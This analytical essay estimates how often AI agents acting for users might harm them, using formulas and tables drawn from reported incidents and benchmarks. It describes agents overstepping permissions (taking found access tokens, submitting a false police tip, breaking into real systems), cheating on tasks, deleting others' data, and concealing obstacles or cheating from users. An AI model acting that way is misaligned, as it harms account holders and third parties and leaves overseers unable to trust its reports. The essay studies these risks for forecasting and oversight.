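A misaligned agent, which acts against its user's wishes with no outsider involved, may do nothing that a bank or an email provider can detect as unusual. An intruder usually leaves some sign, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a flood of requests from one app. Suppose Dana asks her agent to clear out old newsletters and it also deletes a year of emails from her son's school. Google sees the usual app using a valid token to delete emails, which the token allows. Only Dana knows that she didn't want those emails deleted, and she may not look for them for months.

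Several defences against outside attacks do little when the agent itself misbehaves. Short-lived tokens don't help, because the provider keeps renewing them for its own agent, and people revoke access only after somebody spots a problem. Spending limits and ways to undo actions still work. Forgotten connections are less of a worry than in an outside attack, where a thief could use one for years, because an agent that never does any work in an account has few chances to damage it.

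### Counting harmful actions

The exposure formula counts the accounts a failure could reach. For misbehaviour, a forecaster also needs to know how much work the agents do:

uncaught harmful actions per week = delegators × tasks per week × harmful actions per task × share not caught in time

If 10% of 250 million adults, or 25 million people, each gave an agent 10 tasks a week, agents would receive 250 million tasks a week.

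| Harmful actions per task | Per week, before any are caught | If half are not caught in time | If a tenth are not caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million | 250 | 125 | 25 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 |

Each delegator hands over 520 tasks a year. If agents take one harmful action per 10,000 tasks, about 5% of delegators would experience at least one each year. At one per million, about one in 2,000 would.

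How long a person has to catch an agent's mistake depends on the action. Gmail keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, so Dana has that long to recover the school emails. But someone has to catch an email to the wrong client before the agent sends it, and people who are used to approving requests will miss some of these mistakes.

The risk of an agent sending harmful emails without asking applies only to the 3.5 million people forecast to have an agent that acts alone in their main inbox. If each agent does 10 tasks a week, together they would take 35 harmful actions a week at the lowest rate in the table and 3,500 at the highest.

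### Errors, overstepping and unwanted aims

Agents can do harm in three ways, and the formula doesn't suit them equally well:

- *Ordinary error* is a failed attempt at what the user wanted. Dana asks her agent to send a tax form to her accountant, and it picks another contact with the same surname.
- *Overstepping a permission* means serving the user's goal by means she didn't allow. Dana asks for her old phone bills, and the agent, unable to log in, requests a password reset and takes the link from her inbox.
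- *Pursuing aims the user would reject* means that the goal itself isn't hers. An agent might falsify its record of what it did so that she won't restrict it.

Ordinary errors probably come closest to occurring at a steady rate per task. Overstepping depends on how often agents meet obstacles. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check that a challenge can be solved, because agents often look for another way when a task can't be done as given. If a phone company's login page broke, many agents could look for another way in on the same day.

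The formula is least reliable when an agent has unwanted aims. Such an agent might behave well through thousands of small tasks and misbehave only when it had something to gain, so a forecaster could learn little from a clean record. Most of the evidence about this kind of misbehavior comes from simulations. Anthropic's researchers describe models that acted against a user's instructions to protect another model or steer a human coworker.

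Users often complain that agents do more than they were asked. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 7% as unauthorised access. A report can have several labels, and nobody has verified the reports.

### Claude on real websites

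Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups what Claude models did on outside websites into four categories. The models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool.

In July, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logins, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting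 forms. The case falls somewhere between making an error and overstepping.

No account holder was involved, and the police flagged the tip as spam. The most useful detail for a forecaster is that Anthropic found the tip 72 days after Claude sent it. This delay suggests that the share of harmful actions not caught in time could be high wherever nobody is looking for them.

Two other cases come closer to account access. In both, Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model that Anthropic offers to selected partners, used access tokens that nobody had given it for that purpose. It found working tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. While working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, it also took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

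An agent that uses any token it finds would be dangerous in an inbox full of password reset links. In these cases, though, the people affected were website owners, and Anthropic knows of no case that involved customer data. It describes most of the behaviour as persistence, where Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The cases are examples, not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens per task.

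### Cheating and silence in tests

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, does provide rates. One of its benchmarks, which covers 20 models, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 8.0% and 18.6%, so knowing which company made an agent isn't enough to tell how often it will cheat.

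Some of this cheating, such as tampering with the scoring system, doesn't affect anyone's account. Other scenarios are closer to harming an account holder. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. Losing Dana's school emails would be much the same kind of failure.

Agents can also mislead people by leaving things out. OpenAI's November launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce this behavior, according to the post. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it under "Blocker Deception".

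When an agent doesn't mention an obstacle, the account holder is harmed only if she relies on the result. Suppose Dana asks an agent to check all her card statements. It can't open the March one and reports only that it found no duplicate charges. Nothing has happened in her account, but she won't dispute a charge she doesn't know about. In the formula, failing to mention obstacles mainly raises the share not caught in time. One of the models that got worse at mentioning obstacles has the best score on Gray Swan's benchmark, so a forecaster shouldn't use one measure as a stand-in for the other.

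Asking an agent what it did may not reveal that it misbehaved. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why test rates don't carry over

Multiplying Gray Swan's rates by 250 million tasks would give 2 million cheats a week for the best model and 157 million for the worst. Neither figure is a forecast of harm, because testers choose scenarios in which cheating is possible and because many cheats hurt nobody. A forecaster needs two more fractions:

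harmful actions per task = share of tasks that offer a chance to cheat × test rate × share of cheats that harm someone

Nobody appears to have measured what fraction of everyday tasks offer a chance to cheat, or what fraction of cheats do harm. If the fractions are 1% and 5%, the best model causes 4 harmful actions per million tasks and the worst causes 314, which comes to 1,000 and 78,500 a week. Both percentages are invented, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the results could be a hundred times too high or too low.

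An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model would score 8.0% if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others. A person whose weekly chore resembled one of those two would encounter cheating every week, while most people would never encounter it.

Rates for the same company's models vary even more between settings. In the UK institute's hacking test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with live internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers what went wrong in that test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers other tests, in which a partner's mistake left Claude models connected to the internet and the models broke into real outside systems.

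| Event counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations | 43 runs of the UK test | 9, or about 1 in 5 |
| Claude broke into a real system | 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests that might have had internet access | 3, or 1 in 47,000 |
| Claude broke into a real system | 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work | 4, or 1 in 120 million |

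The last row looks reassuring mainly because it includes many transcripts in which Claude probably couldn't have reached a real system if it had tried. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them further. The UK test looks more alarming than it should, because hacking exercises reward persistence and ingenuity in getting past obstacles.

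Anthropic thinks the break-ins are unlikely to happen again in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right when the task is Dana's newsletters. But Claude's belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain the break-ins, because Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real.

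Monitoring of real work is a better starting point. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the earlier Mythos Preview model, gives two upper limits. Monitors found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single response, and one task can require many. If each task takes 20 completions, the limit for data transfers is 40 per million tasks, or 10,000 a week at 250 million tasks a week, though the true rate could be far lower.

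The same notes report a stress test in which evaluators wrote the opening of the model's response. The model then behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time. The two results measure different behaviour, but treating the stress-test figure as the rate in normal use could overstate that rate by a factor of a thousand or more.

All these rates also depend on detection. The US standards agency NIST cautions that its figures on cheating count only the cases its transcript-reading tool detected, and that the tool may have missed some.

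### One fault in a shared model

Millions of people use the same model, so a fault in it can affect all of them on the same day. Suppose a provider with half of the 25 million delegators releases an update that makes its agent delete all unread mail whenever someone asks it to clear out newsletters. If one task in 1,000 is such a request, the update damages 125,000 mailboxes a week, or about 54,000 if the provider withdraws it after three days. At a steady 250 harmful actions a week, it would take four years to harm that many.

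Testing can catch a fault this common. A random sample of 3,000 everyday tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one newsletter request. If a fault affects only one task in a million, a 95% chance of including it requires a sample of 3 million. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would reduce the number of mailboxes damaged over those three days from 54,000 to about 540.

Training can create such faults. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, partly because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, a habit it had picked up from training tasks that did. If Anthropic had missed this, every copy of the model might have had the habit. Two months later Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

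*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its title from an argument for worrying about even trivial cheating, which an Anthropic experiment supports. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model broke out of a simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The company's public models didn't go as far in the same simulations. Flawed environments would make up a much smaller share of a released model's training, so the experiment shows a possible cause of serious misbehaviour but not how common such misbehaviour is.

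Cheating can also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Household agents seldom read each other's work, so this matters more for employers whose agents share files and messages.

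### Whether more users mean earlier warning

When the delegation rate is high, a fault can harm more people, but complaints also arrive sooner, so the company could fix the fault before it does much damage. To compare the two effects with a simple model, suppose a fault harms someone once in every 100,000 tasks, 1% of those harmed report it, the company notices after 20 reports, and the repair takes another week.

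| | 2.5 million delegators | 25 million delegators |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions a week | 250 | 2,500 |
| Weeks until the company notices | 8 | 0.8 |
| Harmful actions before it notices | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful actions during the repair | 250 | 2,500 |
| Total | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| Total per million delegators | 900 | 180 |

With ten times as many users, total harm only doubles, so each user's risk falls by four-fifths. It takes 2,000 harmful actions to generate 20 reports, however many customers the company has.

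The advantage depends on people noticing quickly. If victims take ten weeks to discover what happened, the totals become 4,750 and 29,500, so having ten times as many users leads to about six times the harm. If victims never discover it, as when an agent doesn't mention that a statement is missing, having more users provides no additional warning. More users therefore help most when errors are visible and least when an agent conceals what it does.

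Monitoring by the provider could replace some of the missing reports. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception. The agent did not effectively disable monitors or erase evidence in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But someone still has to run it on the right records. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August, when it was assembling transcripts for an outside reviewer.

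To judge which effect is stronger in practice, forecasters would need a record of each fault with:

- the date the faulty version was released and the number of tasks it carried out
- the dates of the first harmful action, the first report and the repair
- the number of people harmed, and whether the cause was error, overstepping or an unwanted aim
- who found it, whether a user, the provider's monitors or an outsider.

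Comparing similar faults in large and small products would show whether early reports offset the wider reach of a large product. The number of people harmed would rise in proportion to the number of users if wider reach dominates, but would barely rise if early reports limit the harm.

Public collections can't yet support that comparison. Reward Hacking in the Wild rates 121 of its reports, or 3.4%, as severe, but doesn't count the tasks that went well. If reports doubled next year, agents might have become worse, or twice as many people might be using them. The reports also come from sites popular with programmers, such as GitHub and Hacker News. Other users may not know where to report a problem, or may blame themselves when an agent loses a few of their emails.
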